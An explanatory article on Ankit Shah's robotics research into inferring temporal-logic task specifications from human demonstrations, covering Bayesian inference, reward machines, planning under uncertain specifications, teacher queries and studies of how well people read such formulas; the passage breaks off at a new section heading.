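# Ankit Shah on inferring formal task specifications from human demonstrations

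## Who Ankit Shah is and why he describes tasks in logic

Ankit Shah is a roboticist who studies how people who know a task but cannot program can teach a robot what counts as doing it acceptably. He earned a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay in 2013. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he earned a master's degree in 2016 and a doctorate in Julie Shah's Interactive Robotics Group in 2021. By his own account, he then became a postdoctoral researcher at Brown University, working on robotics with Stefanie Tellex, George Konidaris and Michael Littman.

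Shah's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* (2021), begins with settings where nobody can say in advance exactly what a robot will have to do, such as homes, space exploration and factories that make many different products. Usually, a software engineer interviews the experts and turns their answers into code. In an interview for AFCEA's *Robots Can Learn by Playing Copycat with Humans*, Shah said that this produces a lot of mistakes and that he wanted the experts to teach the machine directly. *Training Autonomous Agents Like Apprentices*, a research statement from about the end of his doctorate, covers teaching, transparency and trust in robots but not the wider risks of AI, so readers have to infer his position on AI safety from his technical papers.

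### Setting a table as a robot's problem

Shah's standard example is setting a dinner table with eight objects: a mug, a glass, a spoon, a fork, a knife, a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl. A person sets the table a few times while the robot watches. Each complete performance is a demonstration, and roboticists call this approach learning from demonstration.

Most methods in that field treat the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (here, where each object is), a set of actions, the probabilities of reaching each next state when the robot acts, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or to each action in a state. The robot looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, with the largest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on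 the present state and action, not on how the table came to look as it does. An engineer can write the reward function by hand, or the robot can infer the one that best explains the demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

If the fork must go down before the knife in this household, you can't tell from a photograph of the finished table whether the robot did the job properly, because the table looks the same in either order. Shah calls such tasks non-Markov, meaning that success depends on the order or history of events as well as the present physical state.

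For rules of this kind he uses linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 and that engineers have long used to verify hardware and software. Its building blocks are propositions, yes-or-no facts about the world at one moment, such as "the fork is in its place". A trace is the record of which propositions were true at each step of one execution. Three operators do most of the work in Shah's papers:

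- G(x), "always": x is true at every step.
- F(x), "eventually": x is true at some step.
- x U y, "until": y is true at some step, and x is true at every step before it.

The household's rule is (¬knife) U fork, where ¬ means "not". There must be no knife on the table until the fork is there. Four short traces show how this rule compares with F(knife), which requires the knife to arrive at some point.

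| On the table at steps 1, 2 and 3 | (¬knife) U fork | F(knife) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing; fork; fork and knife | true | true |
| nothing; knife; fork and knife | false | true |
| nothing; fork; fork | true | false |
| nothing; nothing; nothing | false | false |

The bottom row is the one that catches people out. An empty table breaks the order rule even though no knife ever came too early, because "until" also requires the fork to turn up. (In Shah's papers the rule carries a condition as well, so that it applies only when the robot is in a position to place the fork.)

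### His case for formulas

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, which Shah, Kamath and colleagues presented in 2018, opens with a friend watching someone play a quest-based video game. The friend will probably understand what a mission requires well before being able to play it. Shah and colleagues argue that human apprentices generally understand a task before they can do it, and that most work on learning from demonstration has missed this because it tries to learn a policy or a reward directly. They want the robot to first learn a specification, a statement of which ways of carrying out the task are acceptable.

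*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, the journal version by Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), explains how a specification helps the robot. A robot that can already judge an attempt can practise in a more focused way and try acceptable sequences that no teacher showed it. If it can state its specification, it is also more transparent about its objectives than a robot that only imitates, which matters most in places like factories and disaster zones, where mistakes have serious consequences. Engineers can use the same formula to build a controller that verifiably satisfies it, or run it as a monitor alongside a working robot.

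The comparison with learned rewards rests partly on *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017). Arnold and his colleagues criticised the turn towards inverse reinforcement learning as a way to guarantee ethical AI, and argued that people and machines need explicitly represented norms to coordinate and reason morally together. Shah and his co-authors take from them the narrower point that recovering the task specification from a robot's learned reward function is not trivial.

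The apprentice argument is weaker than its place at the front of the papers suggests. It is a good reason to separate the standard for a task from the skill of doing it, but a reward function does that too, since it can score an attempt that the robot could not yet make. Logic would have an advantage if it could express standards that rewards cannot, or if people could read a standard written in logic but not one written as a reward.

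### Rewards, memory and degrees

A patrol shows the limits of ordinary Markov rewards more clearly than setting a dinner table does. Objects on the table stay where the robot puts them, so "knife on the table, no fork" arises only if the robot has broken the rule, and a Markov reward can penalise that state when the robot reaches it. In the patrol Shah mentioned in the AFCEA interview, a robot visits certain waypoints before coming home. Its position at the door doesn't show where it has been, so a reward for arriving there is the same whether or not it visited the waypoints.

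Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), including Littman, one of Shah's supervisors at Brown, made the limit precise in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They proved that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks, when the state is only its position. A smaller example, with two states and two actions, shows why this happens. The agent must use each action in exactly one state, which it can do in two ways. For both ways to be optimal, each action must be optimal in each state, but then using the same action in both states is optimal too.

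Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does.

But the proof applies only to rewards that are Markov with respect to the environment's own state space, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out. If the patrolling robot's state includes one extra bit recording whether it has been to the waypoint, a reward for coming home with the bit set is Markov. Abel and colleagues left rewards that depend on history for later work, partly because learning from a whole history gets harder as the history grows. There is also a way around the limit that doesn't use logic. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional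 Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies.

So a formula is better seen as a source of rewards than as an alternative to them. It determines which parts of the history the robot has to remember, and the robot can then maximise a reward over a state that includes them. Shah uses formulas this way. The 2018 paper lists "reward signal" among the uses of an inferred formula, and his later planning method turns uncertain formulas into an ordinary MDP. Abel and colleagues distinguish the task the designer has in mind from how to convey it to a learning agent, and they propose reward as a way to convey it. LTL is a candidate for expressing what the task is.

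Memory does not fix another weakness of formulas, which is that they sort executions only into acceptable and unacceptable. A robot that puts the knife down a moment too early fails just as completely as one that never brings the plates. Signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as distance and speed, does have a scale. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes its "robustness" semantics, which assigns a real number to how far an execution satisfies or violates a formula. If a robot arm must stay ten centimetres from a glass, fifteen centimetres scores better than eleven. But this score measures distance from a threshold, which need not match how much anyone minds. Rewards can express how much someone minds if somebody can set the numbers, but Abel and colleagues cite Littman's earlier remark that it is hard to choose a meaningful penalty for dropping a clean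 fork. Shah's own method attaches probabilities to formulas, but these measure the robot's doubt about which formula the teacher means, not how serious a violation is.

### Whether people can read the formulas

Much therefore depends on readability. Shah expects experts to read LTL but not to write it, conceding in his research statement that formal languages "can be unwieldy" for them compared with giving a demonstration. His evidence that experts can read it is limited to one mission commander, who had the developers on hand, in a project with the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. He reports that the logical structure of the formulas let the commander follow the model's reasoning when the two disagreed.

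Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, ran the most direct test of the general claim in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. They first looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. They then recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases. Each case showed a starting position in a grid game of capture the flag and an STL specification for the blue team's plans, and the participant had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. The possible answers were valid, invalid because no plan could meet the specification, and invalid because some plan that met it would lose.

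Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. That is better than guessing at random among the three options, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did lean toward "valid". They judged most of the valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of those that left room for a loss, and safety checks are meant to prevent that mistake.

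Unfamiliar symbols do not explain the result. Siu and colleagues showed some cases as indented English text and others as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but neither format made a significant difference. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score a little higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). But the 13 who rated themselves familiar were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

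It is unclear how far this result carries over to Shah's formulas. They are simpler, consisting of short "always", "eventually" and "this before that" clauses with no numerical thresholds or time intervals. But they can get long, because Shah and colleagues write out every pair of subtasks whose order matters, so a strict order over the eight objects on the table takes 28 clauses. Participants in the experiment had to judge whether everything a formula permits is acceptable, and a teacher would have to make the same judgment to approve a robot's specification.

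A line of studies on how people understand LTL began at Brown after two of the researchers attended a robotics talk that introduced LTL with a mistake neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students on a logic course and researchers who already knew some LTL. When translating formulas into English, two groups of students got 23% and 24% of the answers wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong. When translating English into formulas, both groups of students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%. One of the most common mistakes was to read "x until y" as if y need never happen. About half of one group of students made that mistake, as did nine of the eleven in the other. Shah's order rules depend on "until", and someone who misread it this way would think an empty table satisfied them.

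Experts make mistakes with LTL too. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed people at and around a 2023 research symposium on LTL over finite traces, the version that suits tasks with an end. About 20% of the participants' descriptions of formulas were wrong, as were 34% of the formulas they wrote. Some of the group later built a free online tutor. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) report that about 254 users got 23% of 2,261 questions wrong. For the capture-the-flag task, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, in which people learn by working through problems, in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, but according to the paper's subtitle, the logic stays tricky "even when showing your work".

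These numbers count more against having a teacher approve a formula by reading it than against the rest of Shah's programme. At the symposium, people judging whether a particular trace satisfied a formula were wrong only 8% of the time, and Siu and colleagues recommend showing example executions next to a specification. A teacher who watches a robot set the table and judges whether the result is acceptable has an even easier job, because there is no formula to read. Shah's later experiments use that kind of judgement. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), too, the teacher only labels traces and answers questions in plain language. The planner and the monitor can still use the formula even if the teacher can't read it.

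## How a formula is inferred from demonstrations

Shah's first method uses only finished demonstrations. From these, the robot computes a set of candidate formulas and the probability that each is the one the teacher means. The set and its probabilities are called a belief over formulas. In the 2018 paper, Shah and colleagues call this computation Bayesian specification inference.

The method needs a trace of each demonstration, so someone must supply a list of propositions and a program that determines from raw measurements whether each one is true. For the dinner table, a motion-capture system tracked the objects and the demonstrator's wrists. The proposition "the fork is in its place" was true whenever the fork lay within a set tolerance of its proper position. The method uses only these observed facts, not the actions behind them.

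### What a formula can contain

LTL allows infinitely many formulas. Shah and colleagues keep three kinds of clause, based on patterns that Dwyer and colleagues identified in 1999, and join them with "and":

- G(x): a constraint x always holds. The demonstrator's wrists never come too close to the centrepiece.
- c → F(x): if condition c holds at the start, subtask x eventually gets done. If there is dessert, the dessert spoon ends up on the table.
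- c → (¬y U x): if condition c holds at the start, y does not happen until x has.

Inferring a formula then means choosing which constraints, subtasks and ordered pairs to include. The dinner table has one possible constraint and eight objects, which makes 2⁹ = 512 combinations before considering order. The template cannot express a rule like "whenever you drop a fork, fetch a clean one", because conditions are checked only at the start.

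### Which formulas are likely in advance

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a formula given the demonstrations is proportional to its prior (how probable it was beforehand) times its likelihood (how probable it makes the demonstrations). The prior includes each possible constraint and each subtask with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues offer three priors for the orderings, and the user picks one.

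| Prior | An ordering it allows | Possible orderings of eight objects |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | all eight objects in one fixed sequence | 40,320 |
| Sets of chains | plate, then small plate, then bowl; the rest at any time | 394,353 |
| Forests | plate first, then small plate and fork in either order | 4,782,969 |

The one-chain prior treats every sequence as equally likely. The chain-set prior shuffles the objects, then goes through them in order, starting a new chain after each one with probability 0.3. The forest prior also shuffles the objects, then adds each one either to an existing tree or as the root of a new one. Bigger trees are more likely to get the next object, so this prior favors long sequences. Even forests can't express some ordinary rules, such as placing the bowl after both the plate and the mug but those two in either order, because each object in a tree has only one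 immediate predecessor.

### How the demonstrations count

Suppose a teacher sets the table five times and puts the plate down before the bowl each time. One candidate formula requires both objects to reach the table. A stricter candidate adds a clause requiring the plate to be placed before the bowl. All five demonstrations satisfy both formulas.

The likelihood assumes that a demonstrator ignoring a clause would still satisfy it half the time. A demonstration that places the plate before the bowl is therefore twice as probable under "only plate before bowl" as under "no order at all", and five such demonstrations favour the stricter formula by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. In general, a formula with N clauses gets a factor of 2ᴺ from every demonstration that satisfies it. With the published settings, the chain-set prior partly offsets this by making "no order at all" about 3.4 times as probable as the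 stricter formula, which reduces the odds to roughly 9 to 1.

This preference for the narrowest rule that fits comes from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who called it the size principle. It matters a great deal when all the examples are good, because a formula that permits everything also fits them. Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that scored every satisfied formula equally. The belief then put more probability on simple formulas that ruled out very little.

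Teachers make mistakes, so a demonstration that violates a formula counts heavily against it but does not rule it out. The stated aim was for one violation to cancel the contribution of four demonstrations that satisfy the formula.

### Searching by sampling

The dinner table task has about 202 million candidate formulas under the chain-set prior and 2.4 billion under the forest prior, including the 512 combinations of the other clauses. Shah and colleagues sample from these candidates using WebPPL, a programming language in which they write the prior as a short program that generates random formulas.

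The sampler holds one formula and proposes another. Shah and colleagues illustrate this in the final journal version (2023) with a teacher who does two subtasks in one order and then in the opposite order. The sampler starts from "do both, in any order" and proposes adding "the first before the second". It would move to the new formula if that formula were more probable. But one demonstration violates the new formula, so the sampler would move only with a small probability, equal to the new formula's probability divided by the current one's. The sampler repeats this for 10,000 samples, discards the first 100, and estimates each formula's probability from how often it appears in the rest.

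Inference on a desktop computer took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with fifty. Fixing the number of samples limits the running time, but 10,000 samples cover at most a tiny fraction of the 202 million formulas. A formula can therefore be missing from the belief because the sampler never reached it.

### Navigation and the dinner table

In the navigation tests, a simulated agent visited waypoints in a two-dimensional space while avoiding five threats, whose positions changed with each demonstration. Since the researchers had written the true formula, they could measure how similar an inferred formula was to it by dividing the number of clauses the two shared by the number of distinct clauses across both.

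When four waypoints had a fixed order, the forest prior recovered more of that order from a few demonstrations than the chain-set prior did, but it still had not recovered all of it after 30. The chain-set prior needed more demonstrations but then recovered the formula exactly. When only three of five waypoints had an order, both priors placed the true formula among their five most probable candidates with ten or more demonstrations. When the waypoints had no order, both ranked the true formula first with ten demonstrations. The conference poster by Shah and colleagues summarizes these results as more than 90% similarity after more than ten demonstrations.

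That figure overstates safety. The true dinner-table formula has 12 clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for the objects and three for the order of plate, small plate and bowl. A candidate that lacks only the centrepiece clause is 92% similar to the true formula, but a robot following it could knock the centrepiece over.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues ran TempLogIn, an algorithm by Kong, Jones and Belta that searches systematically from shorter formulas to longer ones. With three clauses it took 33 minutes and found none of the temporal rules, and with five it had not finished after 24 hours. But TempLogIn had a harder problem to solve, because it also derives its propositions from the raw signals. Part of Shah's advantage comes from having the propositions and the template supplied.

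In the dinner-table task, six people gave 71 demonstrations covering four arrangements of the eight objects. With the chain-set prior, the true formula was among the five most probable candidates in all cases. (The journal version weakened the 2018 paper's claim that the method "correctly identified" the formula in all cases.) The forest prior added orderings that the task did not require. With all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula required the fork to be put down before the spoon, an order that all but four of the demonstrations happened to follow.

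Shah and colleagues count such a rule as "extra" and not incorrect, because a robot obeying it still sets the table properly. That is fair if the formula only guides the robot's actions, but if it were used as a monitor, it would reject four of the teachers' own acceptable demonstrations. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) gives over-constrained behaviour as a drawback of learning specifications directly from demonstrations. More demonstrations from the same people won't necessarily help, because people may follow a habit as consistently as they follow a rule.

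### Good and bad examples from air combat

The journal version extends the method to demonstrations labelled acceptable or unacceptable. An unacceptable demonstration mostly counts against formulas that would have accepted it. It does little to distinguish between the formulas that reject it, because a long list of requirements can be violated in many ways. For example, if a formula requires 12 clauses to all be true, 4,095 of the 4,096 possible combinations of true and false violate it.

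Shah and colleagues tested the extension on 24 simulated air-combat exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each exercise had achieved three objectives. Experts also helped reduce the flight data to 11 propositions, such as "the assigned target was hit". The method learned from 18 exercises at a time and predicted the commander's verdicts on the other six. The scores below are weighted F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms for both verdicts. A perfect score is 1. The first two columns come from the preprint by Shah and colleagues, and the transformer appears only in the final version.

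| Objective | Shah's method, chain-set prior | Recurrent neural networks | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and keep air superiority | 0.674 | 0.533 | 0.86 |
| Destroy the target in time | 0.712 | 0.533 | 0.75 |
| Lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft | 0.877 | 0.481 | 0.83 |

The recurrent networks were a weak baseline because they learned only to predict the most common outcome. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, beat Shah's method on two of the three objectives. With 24 exercises, one changed verdict moves accuracy by about four percentage points, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

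Shah's method had an advantage when the training set contained only successes. The transformer approved every exercise, while Shah's method caught 63%, 100% and 63% of the failures on the three objectives. But it also raised false alarms, and on air superiority its F1 score of 0.44 was below the transformer's 0.50. An ordinary classifier trained on only one label gets no signal to predict another, so an anomaly detector would have been a better test. Still, teachers often provide only successes, and the size principle lets the method learn from them.

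The formulas also contained clauses that had nothing to do with the objective. The formula for limiting friendly losses, for example, also required shooting down 75% of the enemy's aircraft and releasing weapons. Both tended to happen in missions that went well, much as the fork tended to go down before the spoon. The researchers could at least find the mistake by reading the clauses one at a time, which nobody can do with a transformer's weights.

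### What the reviewers objected to

Three reviewers assessed Shah and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it. One was delighted to see Bayesian learning combined with temporal logic and called the contribution significant and novel. The other two thought the experiments were too simple. One of them noticed that the paper opens with tasks that people can judge before they can do them, but tests the method on tasks that don't fit that description.

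The air-combat study partly answers this objection because it involves a complicated activity and a real expert's judgement. However, the exercises were simulated, and no robot had to carry out the formula.

The same reviewer complained that the experiments showed only single runs, even though different users would give different demonstrations each time. The journal version averages its air-combat scores over four splits of the data, but it still pools the data from the six people in the dinner-table experiment. It also does not answer the reviewer's question about low-level motor control.

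Researchers have responded more fully to the objection that teachers must give high-quality demonstrations. If failures are labelled, the robot can learn from them too. In his thesis, Shah reports that a robot that chooses how to learn can overcome the limits of a teacher who isn't trying to be instructive, and that users taught a robot to set a table with only five task executions. The method relies on the teacher's verdicts on the robot's own attempts as well as on demonstrations. In 2023, Sobti, Shome and Kavraki took a different approach which, as Shah and colleagues describe it, varies the surroundings so that the expert's next demonstration will be more informative.

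A reviewer wrote that the method scales badly because it must check every formula of one length before trying longer ones. That reason was mistaken, since it comes from the paper's description of TempLogIn, not of its own method. The broader worry about scale was still reasonable, given the sampling figures above.

### A rival likelihood

The coin-toss assumption leaves out how often random actions would satisfy a candidate rule. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), a paper at the same conference, compares that rate with how often the demonstrator satisfies the rule. If the demonstrator always succeeds and random actions succeed with probability r, each demonstration multiplies the candidate's weight by 1/r. The final journal version points out that setting r to 1/2ᴺ gives Shah's likelihood.

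But r is often not 1/2ᴺ. A strict order over three objects takes three clauses, so Shah's likelihood sets the chance of satisfying it by luck at 1 in 8, whereas the true chance when placing three objects at random is 1 in 6. For eight objects, the figures are 1 in 268 million and 1 in 40,320. Shah's likelihood therefore favors long orderings too strongly, and the forest prior also favors them.

Computing r properly requires a model of the environment, which Shah's method doesn't use. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had such a model for a small grid world, where a robot had to avoid lava and, if it touched water, dry off before recharging. From five demonstrations and 930 candidates, their program found the drying rule exactly in about 95 seconds. The program returns only the most probable rule, so a planner can't tell whether another rule is almost as probable.

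The follow-up paper, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021), does not use a fixed list of candidates. (This is Ameesh Shah of Berkeley, not Ankit Shah.) The method alternates between guessing labelled examples that would make the demonstrations more probable and searching for tasks that fit those guesses. The tasks are automata, machines that step from state to state as events happen, and the method identifies one from only one or two expert demonstrations.

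### Where the propositions come from

Recent methods have also loosened Shah's template. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* describes a learner that builds every formula up to a given size, as many as 5.1 million candidates, and discards those that contradict the teacher's labels. In tests with a simulated teacher, it identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every competing formula. It started with ten traces and asked fewer than seven questions on average. The method is limited by formula length. Its experiments include targets of size seven, counting each operator and proposition, while the dinner-table formula has a size of about 60 when written out in full. Shah's template can produce formulas that long because it fixes the form of every clause beforehand.

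*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with faulty recordings. Shah's method tolerates a demonstration that breaks the rule, but it treats the recorded trace as correct. Fahim and colleagues consider every trace that differs from the recorded one in up to a chosen number of true-or-false entries. They then look for the shortest formula that fits at least one version of each demonstration, with some allowance for wrong labels. A sensor that misses the fork for one step therefore does not necessarily rule out the correct formula.

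Both methods still start from a given list of propositions, which is also the biggest assumption in Shah's work. If the teacher cares which way the forks point but no proposition records it, demonstrations can't teach the rule, however many there are. Somebody has to foresee what might matter and write code to detect it, which brings back some of the programming that teaching by demonstration is meant to avoid. The final journal version leaves learning the propositions together with the formula to future work.

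It is still common to assume a fixed vocabulary of propositions, as *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) does. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) goes furthest in dropping this assumption. A reward machine is a finite set of states that records the relevant history of a task and determines when to give reward. The method learns this automaton from raw observations such as images, without being given a formula or propositions. But it learns from the agent's own experience of reward rather than a teacher's demonstrations. The symbols it learns also have no names, so a person would have to work out what each one stands for before reading the result.

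*Video2STL* (2026) automates more of the process but still relies on a fixed vocabulary of propositions. The same vocabulary serves a range of manipulation tasks, so an engineer would no longer have to write a new list for each one. A model trained on images and text turns a video of a task into a sequence of described events and then into candidate formulas in signal temporal logic. It uses successful robot runs to set numbers, such as how near counts as "near", and a separate set of runs to filter out formulas that don't match expert behaviour.

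## How the robot acts on an uncertain formula and questions its teacher

A robot with a belief over formulas still has to choose which object to pick up next. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) treats this as a distinct planning problem, in which the robot looks for a policy that satisfies the belief as a whole. Planners could already work towards one LTL formula, but it isn't obvious what it means to satisfy several when they conflict.

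A small example has three objects (a fork, a bowl and a plate) and two candidate formulas:

- Formula 1, probability 0.3: G(¬fork) and F(bowl) and (¬bowl) U plate. The robot must never place the fork, must place the bowl at some point, and must place the plate before the bowl.
- Formula 2, probability 0.7: G(¬fork) and F(bowl). This is the same task without the plate rule.

Every execution that satisfies formula 1 also satisfies formula 2. (*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* states this the wrong way round.)

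### Four ways to satisfy a belief

An execution scores +1 on each formula it satisfies and −1 on each formula it does not. Writing s(φ) for the score on formula φ and P(φ) for that formula's probability, Shah, Li and Shah define four criteria:

- Most likely: s(φ) for the single most probable formula.
- Maximum coverage: the sum of s(φ) over all the formulas, ignoring their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: the sum of P(φ) × s(φ) over all the formulas.
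- Chance constrained: the same weighted sum over fewer formulas. The designer sets a risk level δ, and the robot keeps the most probable formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ.

| What the robot does | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| places the plate, then the bowl | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| places only the bowl | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
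| places the fork | −1 | −2 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

Under minimum regret, the bowl alone earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while plate then bowl satisfies both formulas and earns 1.0. The robot therefore follows the stricter formula, even though that formula is less likely to be the true one. A teacher who meant formula 2 would accept the plate too. If the teacher would accept an execution with probability p, its minimum-regret reward is 2p − 1, so the robot chooses the execution that the teacher is most likely to accept. In Matheson (2020), *Showing robots how to do your chores*, Shah describes the robot as "hedging its bets".

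The robot tries to satisfy even very unlikely rules. If formula 1 had a probability of only 0.05, placing the plate would still raise the reward from 0.9 to 1.0. Only the discount on later rewards counts against placing it. With the 5% discount per step that Shah, Li and Shah use in their small examples, taking one extra step to place the plate is worthwhile whenever formula 1 has a probability above 0.025.

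The choice of criterion matters most when no execution can satisfy every formula. In one of the paper's examples, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbid a location that a third, with probability 0.8, requires the agent to visit. Maximum coverage makes the agent satisfy the two improbable formulas because it favors satisfying more formulas, while minimum regret makes it satisfy the third.

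Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts whose views all deserve respect, and minimum regret when they come from demonstrations. They suggest the other two criteria when computing time is short and a few formulas hold most of the probability. An earlier workshop poster, *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications* (Shah and Shah, 2019), presents all four criteria as notions of safety. The "most likely" criterion is a weak one, since in the poster's example it gives the robot no reason to respect a plate rule that has a 30% chance of being real.

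### Turning the belief into rewards

All four scores depend on the history of an execution, so the robot must track what remains to be done under each formula.

Formula 1 has four states. In the first, all its rules still apply. Once the plate is down, the plate rule is satisfied, and what remains is "no fork, and the bowl at some point". Once the bowl is down too, only "no fork" remains. The fourth state is permanent failure, which the robot reaches if it breaks a rule. Formula 2 needs only three states because it has no plate rule.

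No finite execution can prove that the fork will never appear, so the method counts a formula as satisfied once only such "never" rules remain. The run ends when every formula has been counted as satisfied or has failed.

Pairing the four states with the three gives 12 combinations, but most of them can't occur. The robot can't satisfy formula 1 and fail formula 2, for example. A search outward from the start finds only five:

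1. Nothing has happened yet.
2. The plate is down.
3. The robot has satisfied both formulas (reward 1.0).
4. The robot has satisfied only formula 2 (reward 0.4).
5. The robot has failed both (reward −1.0).

These five states and the moves between them form a reward machine. Combining it with the physical state of the table gives an ordinary MDP, which any reinforcement learning algorithm for MDPs can work on. Three objects, each in place or not, give the table eight physical states, so the combined MDP has at most 40 states.

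In the worst case, the size of the reward machine grows exponentially with the number of formulas. Just 25 formulas with three states each would have 3²⁵, or about 847 billion, combinations of states. The method is practical only because formulas inferred from the same demonstrations tend to share most of their clauses, so few of the combinations are reachable.

The construction also speeds up learning. The objects move the same way whatever state the reward machine is in, so after one attempt to place the plate, the robot can update its estimates for every state of the machine. In the dinner-table task below, Shah and colleagues found that a robot learned faster and more consistently with these extra updates.

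### Setting the table with 25 candidate formulas

For the full eight-object table, Shah and colleagues chose the belief the robot had inferred from 30 of the 71 demonstrations, because it was the most uncertain. It contained 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most likely. The reward machine had 3,025 states and the objects had 256 possible arrangements, so the learning algorithm had to handle 774,400 combined states.

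The robot learned in a simulation where each attempt to place an object succeeded 80% of the time. Shah and colleagues then ran each learned policy 20,000 times in simulation and 20 times on a robot arm, using motions they had designed beforehand for the arm.

| Criterion | Formulas kept | Correct robot runs, of 20 | Simulated runs that broke a rule, of 20,000 | Distinct orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
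| Minimum regret | 25 | 20 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 20 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 12 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

(Matheson gives six mistakes in 20,000 for the system, but the paper's own count for minimum regret is three.)

The most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, and a robot following it broke a rule about half the time. The robot produced 10,215 distinct orders, but only 6,720 orders are valid, so at least 3,495 of the robot's orders were wrong.

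With δ = 0.3, the robot kept three formulas, none of which was the true one, but it still broke a rule in only 13 runs. Together, the three formulas evidently contained the right ordering rules, so a robot that tries to satisfy all three also follows those rules.

Hedging across formulas reduces the variety of orders the robot uses. Under minimum regret, it used at most 29% of the valid orders, whereas picking valid orders at random for 20,000 runs would have covered about 95% of them. The other 22 formulas in the belief added rules that the task doesn't have. Keeping only four formulas more than doubled the number of orders, and the difference between three and five violations is too small to be meaningful. For a dinner table, δ = 0.1 looks like the better choice, though a designer would have to run the comparison to know that.

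Being able to vary the order is useful when something goes wrong. When an object was hidden, the robot placed the others first and waited for the missing one to reappear. In Matheson's article, Shah points out that a robot limited to one sequence would get stuck waiting for the fork and leave the rest of the table unset.

### Choosing what to ask

If the teacher meant formula 2, a hedging robot will keep fetching a plate that isn't required. More planning can't fix this, because the robot lacks information that only the teacher has. In Shah and colleagues' interactive training, the robot performs the task in a way that it isn't sure is acceptable, and the teacher says whether it is.

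The robot can choose this query using the rewards already in the reward machine. The minimum-regret reward is 2p − 1, so a reward of 1.0 means the teacher will certainly accept the execution, −1.0 means certain rejection, and 0 means even odds. The robot looks for the end state whose reward is closest to 0. In the example, this is the bowl alone, with a reward of 0.4 and a predicted acceptability of 0.7. The robot already knows the verdict on the other two outcomes because both formulas classify each of them the same way.

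To reach the chosen end state, the robot assigns new rewards: 1 for that state, 0 for states on the way to it, and −1 for all others. It solves the MDP again with these rewards, places the bowl without the plate, and waits for the teacher's verdict. "Acceptable" supports formula 2, and "unacceptable" supports formula 1. The robot then updates its belief with the same Bayesian method it uses for demonstrations, and can choose another query.

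This strategy is called uncertainty sampling. If the teacher is always right, it also picks the query with the greatest expected information, since a verdict is most informative when the robot is least able to predict it. But it ignores the harm a bad execution could do. If the robot is unsure whether it may touch the centrepiece, the most informative query may be to touch it. Such a mistake hardly matters with plates and bowls, but it would matter in the factories and disaster zones that Shah has in mind. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* avoids this problem by having the teacher label written traces that no robot has to perform.

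A verdict also doesn't include a reason, so the same 2026 method lets the learner ask in plain language whether, for instance, something required is missing. In its example of a robot that must deliver each object before picking up another, one such hint cut the number of labels needed from 20 to 16. Across the experiments, correct hints saved at most 16% of the queries, so the learner still relies mostly on verdicts.

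### Confident and wrong

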